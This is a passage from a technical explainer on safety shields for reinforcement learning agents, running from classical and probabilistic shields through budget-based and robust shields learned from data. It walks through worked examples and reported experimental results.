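- Record the same reward as for the replacement. "Open" at level 6 then becomes a second name for "keep shut", and the agent has no reason to stop choosing it.

In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training. Under the second answer, the policy may still make many unsafe choices, which never had consequences during training. Even with penalties, training is not guaranteed to remove every unsafe choice.

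They also suggest that the agent submit a ranking of actions instead of a single one. The shield carries out the first safe action and picks its own only if all the ranked actions are unsafe. This follows the agent's preferences more closely and speeds up learning, because the agent can update its estimate for each rejected action as well as for the one carried out. For example, if the shield rejects all three actions in a ranking and picks its own, the agent can make four updates in a single step.

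### Does the agent still learn the best policy?

As in the product construction, the environment and the shield together form another MDP. Any algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on every MDP therefore also converges with a shield. It finds the best policy that the shield permits, which may earn less reward than the best policy overall.

This argument has two conditions. First, the agent must be able to observe the shield's state. Otherwise an action such as closing the valve, which the shield overrides during a hold, would seem to fail at random. For a rule such as "never collide", which concerns one state at a time, observing the environment's state can be enough. Second, a post-shield must choose replacement actions by a fixed rule or with fixed probabilities. If the rule or probabilities change during training, the environment the agent faces changes as well, and the proof no longer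 applies.

The convergence result concerns the long run and does not show whether a shield makes learning faster or slower. It also provides no convergence guarantee for algorithms that lack one without a shield, including most of those that train neural networks.

### Experiments with shielded agents

Alshiekh and colleagues tested post-shields in five small simulations, all on a desktop computer.

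| Task | Learning algorithm | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot visits regions of a 9 × 9 grid in a set order | Q-learning | under 2 seconds | Only the unshielded agents received negative rewards, and the shielded agent tended to learn faster |
| Robot in a 15 × 9 grid with a moving obstacle | Q-learning | under 2 seconds | One of four shielded agents found the best path |
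| Car drives around a block | Deep Q-learning | 2 seconds | The unshielded car still crashed at the end of training, and the shielded car never did |
| 100-litre water tank | Q-learning and Sarsa | under 1 second | All agents reached an optimal policy, the shielded ones much sooner |
| Maze modelled on Pac-Man, with one ghost | Approximate Q-learning | under 7 seconds | The shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode |

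The four shielded agents in the second task handled corrections differently. Each submitted either one action or a ranking of three, with or without a penalty for rejected actions. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path. All four were equally safe, so how they handled corrections affected only their performance.

The preprint contains a harder version of the first task, in which the robot also must not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. On this version, Alshiekh and colleagues also tried a large penalty in place of a shield. The penalized agent still broke the rules and never reached the reward that the other agents did. Another experiment uses the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, but must not surface with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers on board. The shield prevented all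 violations without changing the agent's score.

These zeros follow from the proof when its conditions hold, and the experiments were designed to meet those conditions. In the grid worlds, the abstraction matched the environment exactly. In Seaquest, the agent had to learn from the screen, but the shield read the oxygen, the depth and the number of divers directly from the simulator. The more informative result is that a shield can speed up learning, at least in small environments where much of the difficulty is avoiding accidents.

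Könighofer and colleagues followed the same pattern in a demonstration published in November 2025. A drone has to deliver packages in a grid without hitting buildings or a second drone. To compute the shield, they assumed that the second drone actively tries to cause a collision, so the guarantee covers anything it might do. They used a pre-shield and trained the agent with a version of proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, that accepts lists of forbidden actions. They also trained an agent with the same rewards but no shield.

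The results are averages over five runs of about 120,000 steps each. The shielded agent had no collisions and learned to deliver packages much faster. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but it collided many times while learning. The article gives no total, though its chart of accumulated violations runs up to 1,500. Könighofer and colleagues attribute the faster learning to the shield handling the hard part of the task, evading the other drone, so that the agent only has to learn the route.

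### What a shield costs

The time needed to solve the game grows in proportion to the number of states, but Ramadge and Wonham (1989) noted in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* that this number can grow exponentially with the number of components. Wonham and colleagues give the example of ten machines with five states each, which together have about 10 million states. In the Pac-Man maze, which has at most 90 cells, the player and one ghost can be in up to 8,100 combinations of positions. With four ghosts, there would be up to 5.9 billion combinations.

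Leaving out irrelevant features makes a shield much easier to compute. The drone's shield does not depend on the temperature or the location of the target, so a designer can often compute a shield for an environment in which computing the best policy would be infeasible. Könighofer and colleagues report that the most advanced methods can handle billions of states, but add that real applications may need far more. Someone also has to build the abstraction first, and the time to compute a shield does not include that work.

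A shield can also deprive the agent of useful experience. The agent never visits the states that the shield rules out, and Könighofer and colleagues point out that unsafe states can help an agent understand its task and generalise. A post-shield can slow exploration further by replacing the agent's chosen actions, though picking replacements close to the originals reduces this effect. The shield may even block safe actions, either because its abstraction is too coarse or because it assumes that the second drone is always hostile. One way to restore some of the agent's freedom is to use a probabilistic shield, which tolerates a small risk.

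In the worst case, no shield exists. Suppose the tank with the three-second rule has only levels 1 to 6. If the valve is shut at level 1, the agent has to open it, and three seconds of inflow could raise the water to level 7. Level 1 is therefore dangerous when the valve is shut. So is level 2, because the water can fall to level 1 if the valve stays shut and can overflow if it opens. The same reasoning rules out every level with a shut valve, and then every level with an open one, since an open valve must eventually close. The winning region is therefore empty. With one more level, a shield would exist, because opening the valve at level 1 would be safe (1 + 6 = 7). Reducing the hold to two seconds would also work.

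The designer thus finds out before the agent acts that no controller can guarantee the rule under these assumptions. In such cases, Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirements, if that is acceptable. Even where a shield exists, they recommend a fallback, such as braking or landing, in case the agent ends up outside the winning region.

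## What can be promised when outcomes or sensor readings are uncertain?

A shield exists for the nine-level tank because its water can rise by at most two levels a second, but wind has no such bound. If a gust can push a drone in any direction at any step, however rarely, a series of gusts can carry the drone from any cell into a building. Every cell is then dangerous and the winning region is empty. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the same problem with sensors and actuators, which seldom fail but whose failure can be catastrophic. Ignoring these failures makes the model too optimistic, while assuming that they always happen at the worst moment leaves the agent nothing useful to do.

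The alternative is to put the probabilities back into the model and promise less. Instead of "the agent never reaches a bad state", the promise becomes

probability of ever reaching a bad state ≤ p

As before, a "bad state" can stand for a breach of any safety rule.

Even a generous p can be impossible to meet if the run never ends. Suppose the drone crashes with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step, whatever it does. The chance of a crash is 0.2% over 20 steps and 63% over 10,000 steps, approaching 100% as the flight goes on. Designers therefore often consider only the next h steps, where h may be the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

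To judge an action, the designer first computes how safe the agent could be afterwards. Let V(s, h) be the lowest probability, over all policies, of reaching a bad state from s within h steps. It is 1 if s is bad, and 0 if s is not bad and no steps remain. Otherwise

V(s, h) = the minimum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′, h − 1)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The sum is the risk of action a, meaning the probability of a bad outcome if the agent takes a now and then behaves as safely as possible. Computing these risks takes time proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

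### A limit on each decision

The simplest probabilistic shield permits an action if its risk is at most some threshold ε. In a tight corner, though, every action may exceed the threshold, and the shield then needs a fallback such as the least risky action. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, avoided this with a relative threshold δ between 0 and 1. Their shield permits action a if

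δ × risk of a ≤ risk of the safest action

At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. At δ = 0.5 an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has at least one action available. But if the safest action carries no risk, the allowed risk is zero for any δ above zero, and the shield blocks every action that carries any risk.

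Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on Pac-Man, using probabilities for the ghosts' moves estimated from observations in small mazes. Leaving out the dots that Pac-Man collects cut the model of one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². They looked only ten steps ahead and treated each ghost separately, which brought the largest computation down to less than six hours on one processor core. In a 9 × 7 maze with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the figures were 7% and 1%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the shield raised the average score from −129 to 340, but the agent still won no games because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded.

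In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) reduced the computation further by calculating risks during the run, and only for decisions that the agent could soon face. They also trained agents behind such a shield to play a two-player version of Snake. In most experiments, these agents' final policies were less safe than those of agents trained without a shield, which is a further reason to keep the shield in place after training.

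A more basic weakness is that the risk of an action depends on the agent playing safe afterwards, and nothing holds the agent to that. Suppose action A is harmless, action B ends badly one time in ten, and the limit is 0.1 over four steps. Taking B once meets the limit. But before each step the shield computes the risk of "B now, then only A", finds that it is 0.1, and permits B again. An agent that takes B four times has a bad outcome with probability

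1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

With a threshold of 0.05 and 20 steps, the same calculation gives 64%. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can break the rule with high probability. They mention a stricter shield, based on the worst possible behaviour after each action instead of the best, but note that it could leave the agent with no permitted action.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* discusses a similar example and deliberately accepts the weakness. One alternative is to permit B only if the agent has not used it before, but such rules tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they restrict an agent because of past risks that turned out well. Forbidding B altogether would work in the example, but in general this approach can block every action even when safe policies exist.

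### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A classical shield makes every policy obey the rule and never interferes with a policy that already obeys it. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, May 2026) proves that no shield can do both in every environment when the rule sets a probability limit strictly between 0 and 1.

The counterexample has only five states and can be pictured as a drone at a junction. The wind blows the drone into the left or the right street, each with probability 0.5. In either street, the drone can land safely or fly on, which always ends in a crash. The constraint is that the probability of a crash must not exceed 0.5.

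| In the left street | In the right street | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Land | 0 |
| Fly on | Land | 0.5 |
| Land | Fly on | 0.5 |
| Fly on | Fly on | 1 |

A fully permissive shield must allow the first three policies because they meet the limit. The second flies on in the left street and the third in the right street, so the shield has to permit flying on in both. But then it also permits the fourth policy, which always crashes.

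The probability of a crash depends on what the agent would do in both streets, but the shield observes only the street that the drone has entered. In the left street, it cannot distinguish the second policy from the fourth. This problem does not arise when the limit on crash probability is zero, because flying on is then forbidden in each street regardless of what happens in the other.

The example can be adapted to limits other than 0.5. If the drone reaches the junction on only 20% of its flights and lands safely on the rest, the whole flight meets a limit of 0.1 exactly when the part after the junction meets a limit of 0.5. For limits above 0.5, one can add an unavoidable chance of crashing before the junction.

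### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield therefore needs some assumption about the branches that it does not observe. Heck and colleagues define two shields from opposite assumptions.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible everywhere else. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken compared with the safest policy, weighting each choice by the probability of reaching it. The allowance for this total is the limit minus the lowest achievable risk, and if a choice would exceed it, the shield permits only the safest actions. At the junction, the limit is 0.5 and the lowest achievable risk is 0, so the allowance is 0.5. Flying on in either street adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the shield permits it in both. The optimistic shield never blocks a policy that meets the limit, but it can also allow policies that exceed it, such as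 flying on in both streets, which has a total risk of 1.

The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It adds up how much safer the agent has been than the most dangerous policy, and permits risky actions only once this total reaches the highest possible risk minus the limit. At the junction, the highest possible risk is 1 and the limit is 0.5, so the total must reach 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Flying on adds nothing to the total, so the shield blocks it in both streets. This shield always keeps the risk within the limit, but it blocks much more than necessary.

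Heck and colleagues also give an example in which the agent makes two decisions, each between a harmless action and one that fails with probability 0.1. A third step then carries an unavoidable risk of 0.1. The safest policy fails with probability 0.1 and the most dangerous with probability 0.271, while the limit is 0.2. The agent makes its first decision by tossing a fair coin. The optimistic shield permits this because it adds 0.045 to the safest policy's risk, which is within the allowance of 0.1. The pessimistic shield blocks it because it lowers the most dangerous policy's risk by only 0.0405, and a reduction of 0.071 is required.

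Saturated shields lie between these extremes. A shield is saturated if it keeps the limit and could not permit any further policy without losing that guarantee. At the junction, one saturated shield permits flying on only in the left street and another only in the right. A third permits flying on with probability up to 0.3 in the left street and 0.7 in the right, which gives 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. None of the three is more permissive than the others, so somebody has to choose between them. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but their method only approaches such a shield asymptotically.

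The method starts from a shield that permits only the safest actions and works through a log of the agent's choices. For each entry, it computes the highest risk any policy could incur if the shield also permitted that choice, and permits it only if this risk is within the limit. The order of the entries matters because permitting an early choice can leave too little of the risk limit for a more useful one later.

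Engineers can also start without a log and extend the shield after each episode. The shield then blocks a risky choice the first time and may permit it from the next episode on. Extending the shield during an episode would break the guarantee. Whether the wind blew a drone left or right, the drone would immediately gain permission to keep flying on that side. The probability of a crash, calculated before the gust, would then be 1.

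Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four models with between 15 and about 87,000 states, using three agents and three limits per model. The table shows two cases with an agent trained only for reward. Without a shield, this agent's risk was 0.479 in the power-management task and 0.240 in the drone task. "Permitted" is the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged.

| Shield | Power management, limit 0.01: risk | Permitted | Drone delivery, limit 0.2: risk | Permitted |
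|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0 | 77.1% | 0 | 20.7% |
| Threshold (fixed margin above the safest action) | 0.479 | 100% | 0.240 | 100% |
| Built from a log | 0.010 | 79.2% | 0.200 | 65.6% |
| Extended after each episode | 0.010 | 79.0% | 0.160 | 53.8% |
| Built from a log, ignoring the past | 0.009 | 79.4% | 0.054 | 23.9% |

In both cases the threshold shield changed nothing, and the agent exceeded the limit. In many other cases it blocked as much as the classical shield. Jansen and colleagues' relative shield always behaved like the classical shield because every model had a risk-free policy. The pessimistic shield was also too conservative, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the threshold shield with a fixed margin.

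The shields built from experience stayed within the limit and usually permitted more than the other safe shields. In most cases they came close to their final permissiveness within 40,000 steps. They helped little when the agent moved at random in the smaller drone task, probably because random flights seldom repeat and the permissions were tied to particular histories. The shield built from a log permitted 72.2% of choices there, the same as the classical shield, while a version that ignores the past permitted 81.2% at the highest limit. The shields that grow during use handled between 700 and 1,800 queries per second and needed up to 432 megabytes of extra memory, compared with at most 11 megabytes for the classical shield. All of these constructions require complete knowledge of the MDP.

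### A budget that the agent divides

The impossibility theorem applies to shields that receive only the history and the agent's choice. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids it by having the agent declare in advance how it will divide the risk between the branches.

They add a number q to each state, which serves as a budget: the highest probability of a bad outcome that the agent may still incur from there. The run starts with q = p. At every step the agent chooses an action and also assigns a budget to each possible next state. The shield enforces two conditions:

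- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most q.
- No state receives less than the lowest risk achievable from it. A bad state therefore needs a budget of 1.

Before a fair coin toss, an agent with a budget of 0.10 can assign 0.20 to heads and 0 to tails, or 0.10 to each. Both divisions average 0.10. At the junction, the drone can give its whole allowance to one street, or assign 0.5 to each and then choose at random between landing and flying on. In the example with actions A and B, taking B once uses up a budget of 0.1, because

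0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

leaves nothing for the branch in which B turns out well. From then on the agent can take only A.

Safety follows from the two conditions. Once the agent is in a bad state, the probability of a bad outcome is 1, which equals the budget. In any earlier state, this probability is the average of the probabilities in the next states, and the first condition keeps the average of their budgets at or below the current budget. Working backwards, we find that the probability at the start is at most p. This holds whether or not the policy has been trained.

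The second condition ensures that the agent always has a permitted choice, but it requires a reliable estimate of the lowest achievable risk. Value iteration, the standard algorithm, underestimates this risk until it converges, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a variant that gives an upper bound. They also prove that the best policy under exact budgets earns as much reward as the best policy that meets the limit. With estimates instead of exact values, the reward approaches this optimum as the estimates improve, provided that some policy stays strictly below the limit.

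In six simulated environments with limits between 0.1% and 5%, the agent stayed within the limit throughout training. The largest environment, a Pac-Man maze with one ghost, had a safety abstraction of more than 100,000 states. In the four grid worlds, the agent also came close to the maximum reward. CPO and a Lagrangian method also learned to stay within the limit, but earned much less reward in every environment.

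The method makes the learning problem larger because the agent must also learn how to divide its budget. Where the shortest route ran through lava, the shielded agent took considerably longer to train than an unshielded one, which took the risk. The method also requires knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics. *ProSh* (2025) replaces this knowledge with a learned estimate of risk, so its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is.

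### Rules about future risk

A single limit on bad outcomes does not distinguish between a small risk spread over many states and a run that enters a nearly hopeless state. An operator might want a person to take over before the second case arises. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, in *SC2*, a paper from 2026, extend budgets to such rules. They write them in CPCTL, a logic whose formulas can contain probabilities inside other probabilities. Their test rule is

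P≥0.9 (G P≥0.6 (G ¬unsafe))

The inner part is true in a state if, from there, the agent has a probability of at least 0.6 of avoiding unsafe states forever. The whole formula requires that, with probability at least 0.9, the agent stays in states where the inner part is true throughout the run.

The agent now keeps one number for each probability in the formula and assigns new values to the next states, as it did with its budget. Suppose a fair coin toss leads either to a state from which the agent is certain to stay safe or to one from which its chance of staying safe is 0.2. The average is 0.6, so the state before the toss passes the inner test. But the second outcome fails it, so the agent remains in acceptable states with probability at most 0.5. The shield blocks the action that leads to this toss because the outer threshold is 0.9, but would permit it if the threshold were 0.5.

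The logic can also combine several limits, such as a 1% limit on collisions and a 5% limit on running out of battery. It excludes "or" between such requirements and restricts the form of "until". For formulas that meet these restrictions, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli prove that the agent satisfies the formula during and after training, and that the method preserves the best policy among those that satisfy it. The proofs again assume that the designer knows the dynamics. They trained agents in four simulated environments under outer figures of 0.5 and 0.9.

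### When the sensors are unsure

All these methods assume that the present state is known, even if the next one is uncertain. But a camera may report an obstacle ahead with a probability of 80%, and a shield that sorts actions into safe and unsafe has to convert that probability to a yes or a no. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) keeps the probability. The designer writes the safety rules as a probabilistic logic program, in which facts such as "obstacle ahead" carry the probabilities that the sensors supply. The shield uses the program to compute the probability that each action is safe. It multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each action by that action's probability of being safe, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

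Suppose a car's policy chooses "go" with probability 0.7 and "brake" with probability 0.3. Going is unsafe if there is an obstacle, and braking is always safe.

| Action | Policy's probability | Probability that it is safe | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Brake | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.68 |

Without the shield, the car hits an obstacle with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. With it, the probability is 0.32 × 0.8, or about 0.25, which is less than half the original risk but still far too high for a real car. The reduction depends on the policy. If the agent chooses "go" with probability 0.99, the shield lowers this only to 0.95, and the risk falls from 0.79 to 0.76. The method makes dangerous actions less likely but sets no fixed limit on the risk, and the remaining risks add up over repeated decisions.

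The method's main advantage is in learning. When a conventional shield rejects an action, the agent may update its policy as if it had chosen the safe action itself. The reweighting is a differentiable formula, so common training algorithms such as proximal policy optimization can calculate how a change in the policy affects the shielded probabilities. The method has a convergence proof, but *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) notes that it still requires a safety abstraction with known probabilities.

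### Drones in the wind and robots on ice

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a drone example to show what tolerating a little risk can gain. The drone delivers a package in a grid of buildings, and at each step the wind has a 5% probability of displacing it, in a direction that depends on the cell. The shields used a 20-step lookahead and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

Without a shield, the agent learned the shortest and narrowest route, which had a relatively high crash risk. With a shield threshold of zero, it took a long detour around a building and earned less reward. At 0.03 and 0.05, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. Agents with these two shields learned faster and earned more reward than agents with no shield or the zero-threshold shield. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. Each threshold applies to a single decision,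 so a threshold of 0.05 does not guarantee that at most 5% of flights end in a crash.

Until recently, an experiment of this kind required expertise in formal modelling. In June 2026, Pranger and Könighofer published software that computes shields from within ordinary training code (*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*). It comes with MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds with slippery floors and hostile agents. The software generates the shield's model directly from each grid world, so the model matches that world by construction.

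In one of these worlds, a robot crosses slippery tiles beside lava and slides north or south with probability 0.1. Pranger and Könighofer tested shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, averaging the results over five runs. With either shield, the robot earned a high reward early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. Without one, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. Some falls are expected even with a shield because this software also limits the risk of each action, not of the whole run. If no action meets the threshold, it permits the least risky ones.

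In another environment, the robot has to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. The shield used a threshold of zero and assumed the adversary would make the worst possible moves for the robot. The shielded robot soon learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture, while the unshielded one never learned an effective way to escape. With a threshold of zero, limiting the risk of each action also limits the risk of the whole run, because any number of zero risks adds up to zero. The software currently has to list every state of the model individually, which restricts it to small environments.

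## Can the guarantee hold when the dynamics are learned from data?

The shields with probability limits described so far need the environment's transition probabilities. Software can read these from the code of a grid world, but for a real drone someone has to estimate them by trying each action many times and counting the outcomes.

A risk estimated from data can be too low. Suppose a manoeuvre ends in a crash 2% of the time and engineers try it 50 times. The probability that they see no crash is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. In that case the estimated risk is zero, and the shield permits the manoeuvre without limit. Having several actions to choose from makes this worse. If ten manoeuvres each carry the same 2% risk, the chance that at least one has a clean record after 50 trials is about 99%, and a search for the safest action will pick one with a clean record.

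*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces each estimated probability with a range and builds the shield for the worst case within these ranges.

### An interval for every transition

They use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a statistical method from 1934. For an outcome that never occurred in N trials, it is easy to derive. If the true probability is u, the chance of N trials without the outcome is (1 − u)^N. The interval leaves out every u for which this chance is below τ/2, where τ is the error probability allowed for the interval. The upper bound is therefore

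1 − (τ/2)^(1/N)

The shield's guarantee requires all its intervals to be correct. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of their error probabilities, so for 1,000 transitions, setting each interval's error probability to τ = 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005 gives an overall confidence of at least 95%.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler formula, Hoeffding's inequality. It adds the same margin to every estimate, √(ln(2/τ) / 2N), whether the outcome is rare or common. The difference is large for rare outcomes, which matter most for safety:

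| Trials without the outcome | Clopper–Pearson upper bound | Hoeffding margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.1% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 1.05% | 7.3% |
| 20,000 | 0.053% | 1.6% |

Better statistics can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, called the statistical methods then common in this field "quite naive". For a single transition, the Clopper–Pearson bound after 1,000 trials would be 0.37%, and covering 1,000 transitions at once raises it less than threefold.

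### A shield against the worst case

The intervals turn the model into a robust MDP, which has a set of possible transition probabilities for each action. One can picture an adversary who picks the probabilities from these sets after seeing the agent's action. The lowest risk that the agent can ensure from state s is then

V(s) = the minimum over actions a of the maximum over allowed P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

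with V(s) = 1 in bad states. Robust value iteration computes V by applying this equation repeatedly.

Suppose engineers try a drone's action 1,000 times. The drone reaches the intended cell 945 times, drifts into a side street 55 times and never hits the building. The intended cell carries no further risk, and the side street carries a risk of 0.1.

| Outcome | Estimate | Interval | Worst case | Risk afterwards |
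|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended cell | 0.945 | 0.91 to 0.97 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Side street | 0.055 | 0.03 to 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Building | 0 | 0 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The worst case starts from the lower bounds, which add up to 0.94, and assigns the remaining 0.06 to the most dangerous outcomes first. The building gets 0.01, which brings it to its upper bound, and the side street gets the other 0.05. The worst-case risk is 0.01 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.018, more than three times the estimate of 0.0055.

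The shield still limits the total risk with a budget, but it now averages the next states' budgets using the worst probabilities in the set. With a budget of 0.03, the drone can pass on at most 0.013 to the intended cell, because it has to reserve 0.018 for the building and the side street. With the point estimates, it could pass on 0.026.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove two main results about this shield. The first is soundness: if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy the shield permits, even an untrained one, keeps the risk within the limit, and the agent always has a permitted choice.

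The guarantee now involves two probabilities. A 5% limit allows up to 5 runs in 100 to end badly. At 95% confidence, up to one dataset in 20 produces at least one wrong interval, and a shield built from such a dataset may exceed the limit for as long as it is in use.

The second result is near-optimality. For every safe policy in the true environment, the shield permits a policy that earns almost as much reward, and the gap shrinks as the intervals narrow. The proof requires that the lowest worst-case risk be strictly below the limit and that the history in the safety abstraction determine the history in the full environment. In Pacman, the path determines which coins are left, so the abstraction can omit the coins. The second condition fails if the abstraction omits something that changes at random.

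The bound on the lost reward is loose. Suppose the slack is 5 percentage points, every learned distribution is within 0.0001 of the truth, and γ is 0.99. The bound still allows the agent to lose about 41% of the largest possible difference in return between two policies.

### What no amount of data can rule out

An outcome never seen in 20,000 trials may still have a probability of 0.053%. At that rate per step, it would have a 5% chance of occurring over 100 steps and a 99.5% chance over 10,000. If the worst case allows such an accident at every step of an endless run, the worst-case risk is 100% and no shield exists. More trials lower this 0.053% bound but never bring it to zero. According to *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026), PAC guarantees about reaching a state in an unlimited run are therefore impossible in general without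 further information.

One solution is to assume that the designer knows which transitions can occur, though not how often. A designer may know, for instance, that a drone cannot cross three cells in one step. The other is to assume that every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min. If the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed outcomes add up to more than 1 − p_min, less than p_min remains, so no other outcome is possible.

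For an action that has always led to the same state, this test needs about 1,055 trials with p_min = 1% and τ as above, and about 10,600 with p_min = 0.1%. It needs many more when outcomes vary. If two next states are equally likely, each lower bound falls short of 0.5, and reducing the combined shortfall to 1% takes about 165,000 trials. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* describes a different approach, which first uses part of the permitted error to learn which transitions exist. A transition with a probability of at least 1% stays unseen for 1,055 trials with probability at most 0.0025%, however many other outcomes the action has.

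Data cannot confirm p_min, so it has to come from knowledge of the system. The probability of a rare gust or a faulty valve may well be lower than p_min.

### Testing the robust shield

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two versions of each of three environments:

| Environment | Safety rule | Required probability | States in the shield's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming | Choose the fast download at most 50 times in 100 steps | 0.5 | 1,040 |
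| Media Streaming, alternative | Keep a randomly changing danger level at 20 or below | 0.5 | 2,222 |
| Color Bomb Gridworld | Never step on a bomb | 0.5 | 225 |
| Color Bomb Gridworld, second rule | After a bomb, reach a medic within 10 steps and stay there for another step | 0.99 | 4,950 |
| Pacman | Never meet the ghost | 0.95 | 4,624 |
| Pacman Slippery | The same, but one move in ten goes astray | 0.5 | 4,624 |

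The experiments compared four shields, taking between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state. One had the true probabilities and one used point estimates. The other two were robust, one with a known list of possible transitions and one with only a known p_min.

The point-estimate shield often failed to meet the required probability with small and moderate samples. In Pacman it earned high rewards but encountered the ghost too often, so an engineer who looked only at the rewards would have preferred it. Both robust shields met the requirement wherever they could be built.

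In Pacman Slippery, shields could not be built from the smallest samples because the intervals were so wide that even the safest policy failed the requirement in the worst case. The version with p_min also needed a minimum number of samples to determine which transitions exist. With samples just large enough for a shield, the agents were much safer than required and earned less reward than they could have. As the samples grew, their rewards approached those of the agent whose shield used the true probabilities.

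If engineers keep sampling until a shield exists, they undermine the 95% confidence, because the data determine when sampling stops. Confidence sequences allow this kind of stopping because their intervals hold for all sample sizes at once.

The tests can detect large failures, but they are too small to confirm the 1% limit, so confidence in that limit has to come from the proof. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and the published figures average over three random seeds. An agent that breaks the medic rule in 3% of episodes, three times the permitted rate, would still complete 15 episodes without a violation 63% of the time.

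### Learning the risks while acting

RECREG, the method of Goodall and Belardinelli, can also learn the dynamics during training. It trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to minimise risk. At step t, the shield computes the risk of taking the task policy's action and then following the backup policy. It permits the action if this risk is below a limit ε_t; otherwise, the backup policy acts. The step limits add up to at most ε, the limit for the whole run.

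Dividing a 5% risk limit equally over 400 steps allows a risk of 0.0125% per step. This prevents small risks from adding up without bound, as they can when every decision has the same fixed threshold. But the agent can never take an action with a 1% risk, even if it needs to do so only once. Goodall and Belardinelli consider equal division too cautious in most cases and also describe a variant that carries the unused allowance forward.

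Their first theorem states that the risk of the whole run stays below ε if the backup policy's risk at the start is below ε. This holds if the backup policy starts with no risk at all, but the sum of the step limits does not include risks that the agent cannot avoid. Take a run of two steps with ε = 0.1 and a limit of 0.05 per step. In the first step, every action causes a crash with probability 0.09. In the second, the agent can choose between a harmless action and one with a risk of 0.04. The backup policy's initial risk is 0.09, so the condition holds, and the shield permits the risky action in the second step. The total risk is

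0.09 + 0.91 × 0.04 ≈ 0.126

which exceeds the limit. Subtracting the unavoidable risk from ε before dividing up the rest solves the problem.

RECREG has three modes, which differ in how they compute the risks.

In **exact** mode, the designer supplies the transition probabilities, so the shield works from the first step. In four environments, this mode earned more reward than the budget method for known probabilities. In a grid with bombs, its average return was 26.3, compared with 19.0 for the budget method. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety in one environment. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the budget method's lower rewards to its larger learning problem, which grows with the number of actions and possible next states.

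**Model-based.** The agent counts the outcomes of its own actions, and the shield looks H steps ahead in the resulting model. The method assumes that any action that is too risky reveals this within H steps. The finite horizon removes the need for p_min, since an unseen outcome with a probability of 0.053% adds at most about 1% to the risk over 20 steps. The safety guarantee begins once the agent has tried every action in every state about

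(H/ε′)² × |S| × log(|A||S|/δ)

times, up to a constant factor. Here ε′ is the permitted error in the risk, δ the permitted failure probability, and |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions. One of the test environments is a grid of 400 cells with H = 4, and the experiments used ε′ = 0.0005. Even without the logarithm, the formula gives 26 billion trials of each action in each cell. At the reported speed of about 1,000 steps per second, that would take more than 1,600 years. The bound is pessimistic because it allows for jumps to any cell, but it means that the theorem does not explain the results of the experiments.

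A model-free agent learns the risk of each action directly, without a model of the transitions. The guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite training, and the convergence proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, including the dangerous ones.

An experiment in a small Pacman maze shows how much worse an agent can do without that knowledge. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of food and has to avoid the ghost with probability 0.99. The figures are averages over the last 100 training episodes of ten runs.

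| Method | Probability of avoiding the ghost | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning without constraints | 0.396 | 0.989 |
| CPO (limit on the average cost) | 0.973 | 0.485 |
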